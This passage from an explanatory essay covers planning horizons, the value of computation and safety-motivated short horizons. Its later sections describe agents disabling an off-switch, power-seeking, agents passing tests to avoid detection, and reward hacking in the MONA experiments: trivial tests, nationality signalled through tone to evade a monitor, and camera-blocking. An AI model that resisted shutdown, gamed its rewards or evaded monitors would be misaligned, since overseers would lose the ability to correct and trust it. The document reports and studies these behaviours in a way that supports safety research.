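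Lehmann and colleagues also started Aurora with the weather of 1 January but gave it the date 1 June. Within days its temperatures moved to the June pattern, so its long-range skill came from the calendar and not from the starting weather. A fact that is easy to predict can still be useless for choosing an action. For example, summer will be warm whether or not the farmer sprays. To compare actions, a planner has to predict how their results differ.

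Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first forecasts the order of events, such as whether next winter will be cold. The second estimates how the climate's averages would differ under changed conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. A planner needs the second kind, which does not require a forecast of any particular day. The irrigation controller cannot know whether it will rain in 40 days, but average summer rainfall is enough to estimate how much an extra 1,000 litres in the tank would help the crop.

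### How far people can forecast

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The researchers conclude that predictability declines at different rates for different subjects.

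A companion article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), checked whether the specialists' advantage depended on the probability threshold at which a decision maker would act. On nuclear weapons, the specialists did better at every threshold. On borders, which group did better sometimes depended on the threshold. Accuracy on slow-changing subjects is weak evidence of accuracy on fast-changing ones, where a forecaster can't do well by predicting that things will stay the same.

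Other evidence on long-range forecasting is limited because many old forecasts are too vague to score, according to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. One scorable forecast from 1980 predicted that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was roughly 4 percent too high after twenty years. Population is easier to forecast that far ahead than something like the price of wheat, because most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born.

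### Do unpredictable consequences cancel out?

Moral philosophers have similarly proposed that agents may ignore the distant future because their effects on it fade or cancel out. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that nobody can show one act to be better than another without assuming that far-off effects will not reverse the balance of near ones. He called this a large postulate, and suggested in its support that the effects of an act seem to thin out over time into slight changes spread over a wide area. In 1973, the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart compared remote consequences to the furthest ripples from a stone dropped into a pond.

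In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued against the view that an act's effects die away over time. In one of his examples, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendant is Adolf Hitler. Small acts, like large policies, can change who is born, since even a short delay can affect which child a couple conceives. That child's actions affect other people, so the effects of the original act can spread indefinitely.

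According to the cancelling-out argument, the effects do grow but make no difference to the decision. Suppose spraying has foreseeable effects worth V and unforeseeable effects worth X, which could be enormous. If a gain of any given size is as likely as a loss of the same size, the expected value of X is 0, and the expected value of spraying is V. X will almost certainly not be 0, but nobody has a reason to expect it to be positive rather than negative.

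Lenman objects that having no evidence either way is different from having evidence that the chances are equal. He adds that even if the chances are equal, the foreseeable effects are a tiny part of the total, so they provide only a weak reason. This second objection is less of a problem for a planner that compares expected values, since a weak reason is enough to decide when nothing else favours either option.

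Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), defends ignoring unpredictable distant effects in some decisions but not all. In cases she calls simple cluelessness, every story about an act's distant effects has an equally plausible opposite. Helping somebody across the road might delay a driver and lead to the birth of a tyrant, but not helping might do the same. Similarly, a small disturbance in Lorenz's atmosphere changes which days are stormy but gives nobody a reason to expect more storms overall.

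In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect an act to have a large effect in one direction, specific reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving money to a charity that prevents deaths from malaria. Saving lives may change the size of the population, which could make later generations better or worse off by affecting the economy and the environment. The possible benefits and harms can't be assumed to cancel out, because the reasons for expecting each are different.

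A horizon treats complex cluelessness as if it were simple cluelessness. Suppose that spraying may permanently change the region's farming, with a long-run effect of either +30 or −50, and that the evidence puts the chance of the good outcome between 30 and 80 percent. The expected effect then lies between −26 and +14. A program that stops before the effect arrives counts it as 0, though the evidence supports 0 no better than any other value in that range.

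In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney examines how quickly the predictable part of an act's influence fades, to test the view that effects on the very long run mostly determine what people ought to do. In his model, an act may put the world into a better state, but later events unrelated to the act may undo the difference. If such events happen at a constant rate r, the chance that the difference survives for t years is e^(−rt), which is a discount factor of the survival type.

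The number of people affected may grow over the same period. If humanity spread through space at a steady speed, it could grow with the cube of time, so the expected stakes would follow t³e^(−rt). This peaks at 3/r years, which is 3,000 years if r is 0.1 percent a year, and then falls towards zero. A planner that stopped after a century would miss nearly all of the total. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, though under some plausible assumptions it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous gains.

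In *The Scope of Longtermism*, David Thorstad argues that for most decisions the chance of a large long-term effect shrinks quickly as the effect gets larger, and that evidence for good and bad effects often cancels out. Thorstad makes an exception for a few decisions, including the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. Astronomers can calculate the paths of many asteroids decades ahead, much further than anyone can forecast the weather.

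### Fading weight instead of a last date

Uncertainty about a consequence doesn't by itself make it count for less. If the illness in year 30 is equally likely to be 0 or 2 units, its expected size is still 1 unit. The consequence should get less weight only when the uncertainty reduces the expected difference between the options, for instance because the chemical might break down early or the villagers might get another water supply.

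The expected difference then usually shrinks gradually, as with other risks that have no known date. Suppose the chance that the wells still harm anyone starts at 100 percent and falls by 3 percent of its value each year. The expected harm over the 26 years is then 15.7 units, so spraying scores −5.7. A rule that counted only consequences with at least an 80 percent chance would ignore all harm after year 7, even though harm in year 8 is still 78 percent likely. It would count 2.5 units of harm and score spraying at +7.5.

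Irreversible losses are the predictable effects that fade most slowly. If spraying a crop wipes out the last population of a rare plant, the forecast that the plant will be missing in year 500 is nearly as reliable as the forecast for year 5. But the consequence of spraying is the difference from what would have happened otherwise, so it shrinks with the chance that the plant would have died out anyway. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year, the loss keeps 61 percent of its weight after 500 years. A chemical that stays in the ground for decades is also easier to predict than the price of the crop it protected.

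No single horizon or γ fits all of these consequences. Giving each kind of consequence its own discount factor can lead to the problem shown by Pitis's agent, which planned to work tomorrow and played forever. A designer can avoid that problem by expressing doubt as a probability for each outcome and leaving γ to express how much the outcomes matter. When a year passes and the water is still contaminated, the program then raises its estimate of the later harm. It could not do this if it had already dropped year 8 from its calculation.

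## Deciding how far ahead to think by weighing the cost of thinking

A planner that weights each late consequence by its probability still has to stop calculating at some point, because calculation takes time. Rational metareasoning treats thinking one step further as an action like any other, which the planner takes only when the expected benefit outweighs the time it takes.

The statistician I. J. Good laid the groundwork in 1952 by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Type I rationality follows decision theory and ignores the cost of working out an answer, while Type II rationality takes that cost into account. In 1968 Good proposed using Type II rationality to control a chess program's search. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), James Matheson independently published the same idea that year, borrowing it from a theory of what information is worth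 to a decision maker.

Eric Horvitz's *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) applied the idea to programs that have to give medical advice before they can finish their calculations. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied it to game-playing programs, and later researchers usually take the term "value of computation" from their *Principles of metareasoning* (1991).

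### The value of a computation

Suppose a planner has beliefs b and could carry out a computation c, such as simulating one more step, which would change its beliefs to b′. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give a formula for the value of computation (VOC) that amounts to

VOC(c, b) = E[ maxₐ U(a | b′) − maxₐ U(a | b) ] − cost(c)

U(a | b) is the value the planner expects from action a given beliefs b, and E averages over the beliefs the computation might produce. The part in square brackets is the gain from choosing an action after the computation instead of before it. The planner runs the computation with the highest VOC and acts once no computation has a VOC above zero.

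For example, a program estimates the value of action A at 10 and action B at 8. A deeper search will show that A is worth either 12, with a probability of 80 percent, or 2, with a probability of 20 percent. Without the search, the program takes A, for an expected value of 10. With the search, it takes A if the result is 12 and B if the result is 2, for an expected value of 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 8 = 11.2. The search therefore adds 1.2 before its cost is subtracted. If the cost is 0.5, the value of computation (VOC) is 0.7 and the program searches. If the cost is 2, the VOC is −0.8 and the program takes A immediately.

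The whole gain comes from the one case in five where the program changes its choice and ends up 6 units better off. A computation that cannot change the choice has no value, even if it produces new information.

### A different depth for each decision

The same look at A is worth different amounts in different decisions:

| Decision | Expected result without the look | Expected result with the look | Most that the look is worth |
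|---|---|---|---|
| A at 10, B at 8 | 10 | 11.2 | 1.2 |
| A at 10, B at 10 | 10 | 11.6 | 1.6 |
| A at 10, B at 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| All values 100 times larger (A at 1,000, B at 800) | 1,000 | 1,120 | 120 |

If every look cost 1.5, the program would look further only when A and B tie and when the stakes are 100 times larger. After each look, it applies the rule again to its new estimates, so it may search many steps ahead for one decision and not at all for the next. A program with a fixed horizon would put the same effort into every decision.

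Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, calculated how long a program should think when its answer keeps improving as it runs. In one of their models, the answer is worth 1 − e^(−kt) after t seconds, which rises quickly, then levels off towards 1, and each second of delay subtracts c. The program should stop when another moment of thinking would lose as much through delay as it gains, at t = ln(k/c)/k. With k at 0.1 and c at 0.04, it should think for 9.16 seconds. If c doubles to 0.08, it should think for only 2.23 seconds, and if c is 0.1 or more it should act at once. If the value of the answer doubled along with c, the best time would return to 9.16 seconds.

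A program can often stop calculating long before it has an exact answer. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, describe a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a ventilator quickly to avoid cardiac arrest. If she is not, a ventilator could lead to a long hospital stay and a high risk of pneumonia. Their program calculates upper and lower limits for the probability of respiratory failure, and in a typical case the gap between them halved every 36 seconds on a computer of the time.

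Suppose a ventilator is the better choice whenever this probability is above 30 percent. After 72 seconds, the program might have bounded the probability between 45 and 70 percent. Further calculation would narrow that range but could not change the decision, so the program should recommend the ventilator immediately.

In the pesticide case, a four-year search scores spraying at +10. Suppose the program assigns a 10 percent chance to a thirty-year search finding the 26 units of harm, and a 90 percent chance to it finding none. Spraying without the longer search then has an expected value of 10 − 2.6 = 7.4. With the longer search, the program would spray only if it found no harm, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The longer search is therefore worth up to 1.6 units, and the program should run it if the extra computation uses resources worth less than that.

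### Why the exact calculation costs too much

The formula doesn't specify how the planner calculates the value of a long series of computations, each of which may affect whether the next is worthwhile. Hay and colleagues describe this problem as a separate Markov decision process. Each state consists of the results of all the computations so far. In each state the planner either runs another computation, which subtracts c from its reward, or stops and receives the expected value of the action that now looks best.

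They proved that the best policy for this process carries out, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by c. In the example with A and B, learning A's true value is worth 1.2, so if c is 0.1, the average is at most 12. A single run can take longer. Suppose one action succeeds half the time and the other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. Each simulated success of the uncertain action doubles the odds that it is the better one, and each failure halves them. Successes and failures may keep cancelling out, so when c is small, there is no fixed limit on how many simulations the best policy may run.

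Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, consider agents whose surroundings change while they think, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. To decide perfectly when to plan and when to move, the rover would have to solve a problem whose states combine its situation with the internal state of its planning program. They proved that this problem is at most polynomially harder than the original planning problem, but concluded that solving it still takes appreciably more computation. Setting it up may even require running the planning program to the end, which would already give the rover its answer.

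### Approximations

The most common shortcut is to value each computation as if it were the last one before acting. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used this shortcut in a program that plays the board game Othello. The program soundly beat an alpha-beta search that used the same scoring formula, while examining significantly fewer positions. They also showed that the assumption does not hold in general.

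Considering one computation at a time fails when a program needs several computations to change its choice. Suppose a program in the pesticide case scores only the years it has simulated and considers simulating one more year at a time. At year 4 spraying leads by 10 units, and no single year can reduce that lead by more than 1, so the rule gives another year no value and the program stops. It would have to simulate eleven more years before the choice changed. Hay and colleagues proved that the rule errs only by stopping too early, because whenever it recommends another computation, the best policy also continues.

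Hay and colleagues propose a less short-sighted rule, which considers any number of further computations, but only about one action at a time. In simulated choices among 25 actions, it clearly outperformed the one-step rule. In Go, they used a related estimate to decide when to stop simulating games and save the unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per move, their program won 64 percent of games against UCT, a leading search method of the time. The advantage was largest at moderate numbers of simulations, because stopping early led to poor moves when there were few, and the saved simulations added little later when there were many.

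Lin and colleagues tested a one-step rule on an agent that crosses a windy grid. When the agent stayed in place while it planned, their method beat every fixed planning schedule that they tried. In another version, the wind blew the agent away from its goal while it planned. Planning one to three times at the start and then moving was close to the best policy, but their method occasionally planned for too long and got stuck. Predicting the effects of several rounds of planning made results worse because prediction errors accumulated.

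A program can also learn when to stop thinking. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, start from the fact that the benefit of further thinking usually lies between the benefit of one more computation and the benefit of learning everything at once, both of which are easier to calculate. Their program combines these two amounts, subtracts a penalty for computing, and learns from experience how much weight to give each part. In one test it had to predict a yes-or-no outcome, and could give up points to see up to 29 pieces of evidence. It gained 1 point for a correct answer and lost 1 for a wrong one. It scored at most 5.2 percent below the best possible policy and on average 20 percent above the one-step rule.

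Callaway and colleagues also consider an emergency manager who runs simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not be enough to show that a city is safe, while two or more might be. A manager who follows the one-step rule can therefore run none and evacuate the city unnecessarily.

### When a language model should stop reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they have to decide after each token (a word or part of a word) whether to continue. Ayoub and colleagues shortened this reasoning with a discount factor. De Sabbata and colleagues instead charged a fixed price per token, using the reward

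reward = ln P(right answer, with the reasoning) − ln P(right answer, without it) − 0.1 × number of tokens

Ten extra tokens lower the reward by 1 point, so they are worthwhile only if they make the right answer more than 2.7 times as likely. For each question, the model wrote four chains of reasoning. The researchers kept those with above-average rewards, trained the model on them, and repeated the process for five rounds. The questions covered school science, common sense, school mathematics and logical deduction.

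The larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, then used an average of 146 tokens per question and scored 63.5 percent. With a standard method that rewards only correct answers, it used 215 tokens and scored 61.9 percent, a difference in accuracy within the margin of error. The smaller model used 171 tokens instead of 223. Both models also wrote less on questions that they could answer without reasoning.

More recent methods train a system to decide when to stop reasoning. *OS-Pruner* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small separate program to end the reasoning when the expected gain in accuracy no longer justifies the extra length. *Settle* (2026) trains the model itself. It prompts the model for a short answer at successive points in its reasoning, finds where the answer stops changing, and trains the model to stop there. This method doesn't need an estimate of how much a correct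 answer is worth, but if the model reaches a wrong answer early and doesn't change it, the model would learn to stop there too.

Agents that work on long tasks must decide what to work on next as well as when to stop. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that directs other model calls, called workers. In each cycle the controller reviews the workers' findings, proposes further work, weighs the proposals against the remaining budget, and either assigns the chosen work or submits an answer. A language model does this weighing as a written judgement, without calculating the value of computation (VOC).

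They compared it with an agent that had the same workers but chose each action in a single call. Both could make up to 100 model calls per problem, or 1,200 on ProgramBench. The table gives scores in percent, with the simpler agent first:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO ProofBench-Advanced | 30 mathematical proofs | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
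| ARC-AGI-2 | 120 puzzles with coloured grids | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| LongCoT-mini | 507 problems with many linked steps | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| ProgramBench | 200 programs to reconstruct | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The controller did better in all twelve comparisons, partly because it kept working. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, the simpler agent stopped after about 18 percent of its allowed calls, while the controller used most of its own. De Sabbata and colleagues' models had learned to think less, but here weighing the value of further work more closely led to more work. Extra calls alone did not explain the gain. With Opus 4.8, the simpler agent roughly doubled its calls as its budget grew, but its score rose only from 62.7 to 65.3 percent.

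A controller can judge the value of further work well only if it can tell good answers from bad ones. On the proofs, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' confidence in their own answers ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance, while the controller's verdicts did so 88 percent of the time. The gap was smaller with the other two models.

### The regress of thinking about thinking

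Deciding how long to think also takes thought, so a program might first have to decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Lin and colleagues ran into this regress in their analysis, because deciding when to plan took too much computation to ignore.

Deciding how long to think itself takes thought, which threatens a regress. Horvitz and Breese avoid it where a simple formula gives the stopping time. Evaluating the formula takes a short, fixed time, 0.01 seconds in their example, so they add it to the total once. This works only if somebody already knows how quickly the program's answers improve. Dahal and colleagues similarly count the controller's calls against the same budget as the workers' calls, so the question becomes whether the controller helps enough to justify the calls it uses. With Opus 4.8 on ProgramBench, it did not at 400 calls, where it scored 56.6 percent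 against the simpler agent's 62.7, but it did at 1,200.

Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, instead asks which program does best on a given machine. A finite machine can run only a finite number of programs, so for any kind of environment, one program or a small group of programs does better than the rest. Russell calls such a program bounded optimal. It may always look four steps ahead, without calculating whether that is the right depth, as long as no other program would do better on that machine. A bounded optimal program therefore always exists, but the designer still has to find it and decide which environments it should suit.

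Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, argues that how to act, how to deliberate, and how to choose a way of deliberating are separate levels of decision, each with its own best answer, so they don't need to be solved together. At a high enough level, the best answer is usually to do nothing, since more deliberation wouldn't be worth the effort. People also can't act on most of the higher levels, so they face only the first few.

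### Consequences missing from the model

The pesticide program ran the longer search because it assigned a 10 percent chance to late harm. If its model covers the soil and the crop but not the groundwater, that chance is zero. Each further year of search then takes computing time and has no expected benefit, so under the rule the program should stop. Even a search to year 30 would miss the harm to the wells. Horvitz acknowledged in 1987 that decision theory gives no guidance on which facts a model should include.

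A fixed horizon has the same weakness, but a calculated stopping point can be easier to mistake for evidence that nothing important comes later. One remedy is to count improving the model as another computation. Calling a hydrologist before spraying might cost 0.5 units. If the chance of the 26-unit harm is p, the call avoids a net loss of 16 units with probability p. Its expected benefit is therefore 16p units, and it is worth making if p is above about 3 percent.

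Someone still has to supply p, for example from records of how often earlier sprayings had late effects that nobody predicted. Adding groundwater to the model also makes each simulated step slower, which is the trade-off between breadth and depth that Kanwal and colleagues describe.

### Who pays for thinking and who pays for mistakes

The value of computation measures benefits and costs on a single scale, even though they may fall on different people. Suppose the farmer's program counts illness in the village at a third of its real size. The 26 units of harm then count as 8.7, less than the 10 units the crop brings. The program would spray whatever a longer search found, so it calculates that the search has no value. If it counted the illness in full, the same search would be worth 1.6.

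The penalty for thinking raises a similar problem. De Sabbata and colleagues set it at 0.1 per token so that the penalty and the benefit of thinking would be similar in size during training, not to reflect the harm a wrong answer might do. A company that used the same penalty for a quiz question and a question about a drug dose would save equally on both, but any harm from a mistake about the dose would fall on the person who takes the drug.

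Defenders of the rule can blame the utilities and prices the designer supplied. If these account for everyone affected, the rule recommends more thinking when others are at risk, as it does in the example with stakes 100 times larger. Thinking longer does not always protect other people. In the intensive-care case, the patient bears both the risk of a wrong recommendation and the harm from waiting for a better one, so the program can weigh the two on her behalf.

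Thorstad describes a mother who borrows too much because she is busy working out how to pay for food, electricity and her children's education. She cannot repay the loan, and the family loses its home. Thorstad thinks she divided her limited attention rationally, but that taking the loan was still irrational and her family can blame her for it.

By the same reasoning, a program may be right to stop its calculation at year 4, given what computing costs, and still be wrong to spray. The designer has less excuse than the mother, because a designer can usually buy more computing time, while she could not add hours to her day.

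## Horizons kept short on purpose for safety

Some AI safety researchers would keep a machine's horizon short even if it could look further ahead accurately and without extra computing. They argue that a machine that plans far ahead has more reason to gather resources, resist correction and carry out schemes that take a long time.

Suppose a program earns 1 point per step, and its operators plan to switch it off after ten steps. It could instead spend three steps disabling the switch, earning nothing meanwhile, and then run forever. If it counts only the first 12 steps, disabling the switch earns 9 points and leaving it alone earns 10. If it counts 14 steps, disabling earns 11 and leaving it alone earns 10. With a discount factor γ instead of a cut-off, disabling has the higher discounted total when γ is above about 0.89. The program's goal never mentions the switch, and only the horizon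 differs between these cases. How short the horizon must be depends on how long disabling takes and when the operators plan to act. If disabling took one step and the operators planned to act after two, counting four steps would be enough to make it worthwhile.

### Power and the discount factor

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

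POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

V*(s) is the best discounted return the agent can get from state s under a reward function R, and E averages over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, and a state from which it can pick the better of two places to stay has a power of 2/3.

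An agent at a fork can go left, which switches it off for good, or right, through a corridor to three rooms, any of which it can stay in. If every state, including being switched off, has an independent random reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that left is the best choice is 0.5 − γ/4, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0, the agent compares only the off state with the corridor, so the chance is 50 percent. As γ approaches 1, the corridor's reward stops mattering and the chance falls toward 25 percent, because left is best only if the off state has a higher reward than all three rooms.

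Turner and colleagues prove general results of this type, some of which hold for every γ but need strict symmetries between the agent's options. Their broader result, that the best policy avoids shutdown for most reward functions, applies to agents that maximise average reward, the limit as γ approaches 1. They only conjecture that the best policies tend to gather resources when γ is close to 1. "Most reward functions" means most of the ways of rearranging the same rewards among the states, whereas designers choose rewards deliberately. The proofs cover only optimal policies in worlds with finitely many states, not the imperfect policies that real programs learn.

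A low γ does not entirely remove an agent's motive to seek power. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), agents with a lower γ might gather short-term power, while agents with γ near 1 might gather long-term power.

### A proposal to prohibit long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) turned this concern into a policy proposal. The paper argues that if people train an advanced system to maximise its reward and may later withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop when it gets the chance. It extends the argument from reinforcement learning to every agent that plans over the long term.

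Cohen and colleagues also doubt that tests would reveal the danger. An agent that plans past the end of a test has a reason to pass it, so passing is weak evidence of how the agent will behave later. They therefore propose barring developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them.

Such a rule needs a way to recognise a long-term planner. Limiting the number of steps a planner simulates would not work, because a planner like the one in *HaM-World* simulates only six and can still get most of a plan's score from its terminal value. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, proposes a rule based on how autonomously an agent operates. An inspector can count an agent's actions between human approvals more easily than work out how many years its terminal value covers, but an agent that takes few actions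 may still plan far ahead.

### Training on one step and an overseer's judgement

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, a training method from Google DeepMind, keeps the horizon short while still teaching an agent to do long tasks. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designer would not want. They focused on hacks that need at least two steps.

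The agent takes one step, such as a single reply or move. An overseer, who may be a person or a model standing in for one, then estimates how much the step will help with the rest of the task, without seeing what actually follows. The training algorithm adds this approval to the step's immediate reward and adjusts the agent to increase the sum:

action = argmaxₐ [ r(s, a) + approval(s, a) ]

The algorithm evaluates each step without counting rewards from later steps, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. The agent therefore gains nothing by preparing a hack for later, although it can still gain by making the overseer overrate the current step.

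The formula is a one-step look-ahead in which a person supplies the terminal value. In the pesticide case, a hydrologist could enter the harm to the wells as the approval value for spraying.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the exact value of continuing optimally, the agent's policy is optimal. If the approval equals the value of continuing as a human expert would, the agent does at least as well as the expert and can do better.

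### What ordinary training did, and what MONA did

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three test environments. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods received the same rewards at each step, but ordinary training also let later rewards influence earlier steps.

In the coding environment, the model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The agent earned a lower measured reward, but its programs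 did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen.

In the lending environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then based its decision on that summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70 percent of the time and nationality always did. With +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could score at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

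The ordinary agent scored more than that without alerting the monitor because it had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the form, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made almost no difference.

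The third environment was a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can score with both. Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of steps that training took into account, and longer horizons led to more camera-blocking. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. When blocking the camera took more boxes, a longer horizon remained safe, but a designer seldom knows in advance how many steps a scheme would need.

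### The cost in performance

MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary training. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have taught AlphaGo this move, since no overseer would have approved it. Go has an exact score, so using MONA there would weaken play and add little protection. In the coding environment, where the score was a poor measure of the goal, MONA improved the real result.

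In 2025 MONA's developers advised against using it for the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited, and recommended better monitoring first. They developed it for systems that people can no longer evaluate reliably. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step, such as a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, so designers have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

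The approval must also not depend on what actually happens. In one experiment with the loan task, a frozen model finished the task after each summary, and its score served as the approval. The agent learned to influence the frozen model through the summary's tone, and the discrimination returned. Using a prediction market to set the approval could fail in the same way, because traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a high score.

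### Follow-up work

A system with many users would need approval from a model, because people could not judge every step. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested model approval in the camera environment using two simple classifiers, one predicting the intended behaviour and one predicting the hack.

| Training | Runs with the hack | Runs with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
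| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The agent in the last row hardly ever completed the task, so its lack of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setting once. Longer training could bring back either the agent's ability to complete the task or its hacking.

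*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists MONA among the remedies for agents that work on long tasks. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) is more cautious about this kind of remedy. Based on experiments in small grid worlds, it concludes that changing how training assigns credit to earlier actions may not be enough by itself, because capable models exploit any reward that only approximates the goal.

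### Harms that nobody aimed at

A short horizon removes a reason to cause distant harm, but the harm can still happen, as it does when a short-sighted program sprays without a hydrologist's approval score. Farquhar and colleagues similarly concede that a short-sighted agent can find a reward hack by accident if the preparation happens to earn immediate reward, but they argue that this is much less dangerous than searching for one.

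This reply is convincing for schemes that need many coordinated steps, such as disabling a switch while appearing to cooperate, because an agent is unlikely to complete them by chance. It is much weaker for side effects such as the contaminated wells, which require no scheme.

### Hidden incentives in short-sighted learners

Setting γ to 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which cooperating lowers an agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step. An agent that maximises only its immediate reward should never cooperate, so frequent cooperation shows that training has responded to later rewards.

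Simple learners with γ at 0 passed the test. The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these agents cooperated, because the selection favoured learners that had collected the later points. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs without this selection. This happens because an agent that usually repeats its last action tends to cooperate just after cooperating, when rewards are high, and wrongly credits those rewards to its present action.

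Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that had to predict which articles users would click. It could raise its accuracy by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. With selection among learners, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Only learners with an accuracy above 60 percent showed this effect, which suggests that stronger systems are more likely to show it. The simulation assumed that showing people a topic makes them more interested in it, so it does not measure how far real services change their users.

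One attempted fix was to move the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could profit from changes it had made itself. This largely solved the problem in the simple game but not in the news simulation. A company could reintroduce the same incentive by training recommenders on single clicks and then keeping whichever version retained the most users over a year, because that selection would have a one-year horizon.

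### Competition

Companies have commercial reasons to build machines that plan further ahead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) says the leading AI companies increasingly focus on agents that plan and pursue goals by themselves across almost all the tasks people can do. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that the same abilities make AI both valuable and harder to contain, and that slowing American companies could give China an advantage.

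A developer that voluntarily shortens its agents' horizons may lose customers to one that does not. This supports binding rules like those Cohen and colleagues propose, though rules in one country would not end the international race. The competitive pressure is weaker where measured results are unreliable, since a customer who wants working programs is better off with the MONA coding agent.

### Who looks further if the machine does not

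Keeping a horizon short for safety conflicts with the moral case for counting later harms, because it leaves out the people harmed later, as any short horizon does. MONA can avoid this conflict when somebody already knows of a later harm, because the overseer can consider thirty years of consequences when giving approval, while the program optimises over one step.

The conflict remains when the machine could predict a harm that its overseers would miss. Suppose a machine that plans thirty years ahead would avoid an unnoticed loss of 16 units in every decision, but in one decision out of a hundred would follow a harmful scheme that nobody understands. The short horizon is better on average if the scheme does more than 1,600 units of damage. Nobody knows how often a real system would follow such schemes or how much damage they would do, so people who agree about the value of later welfare can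 still disagree about the horizon.

The machine could also tell its overseers what it predicts and let them judge. Farquhar and colleagues let an agent explain its action before the overseer scores it, but warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely, because a persuasive explanation benefits the agent even if it is false. Overseers would be safer getting the forecast from a hydrologist, or from a separate program whose reward does not depend on whether the farmer sprays.

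## How language models weigh sooner against later when asked

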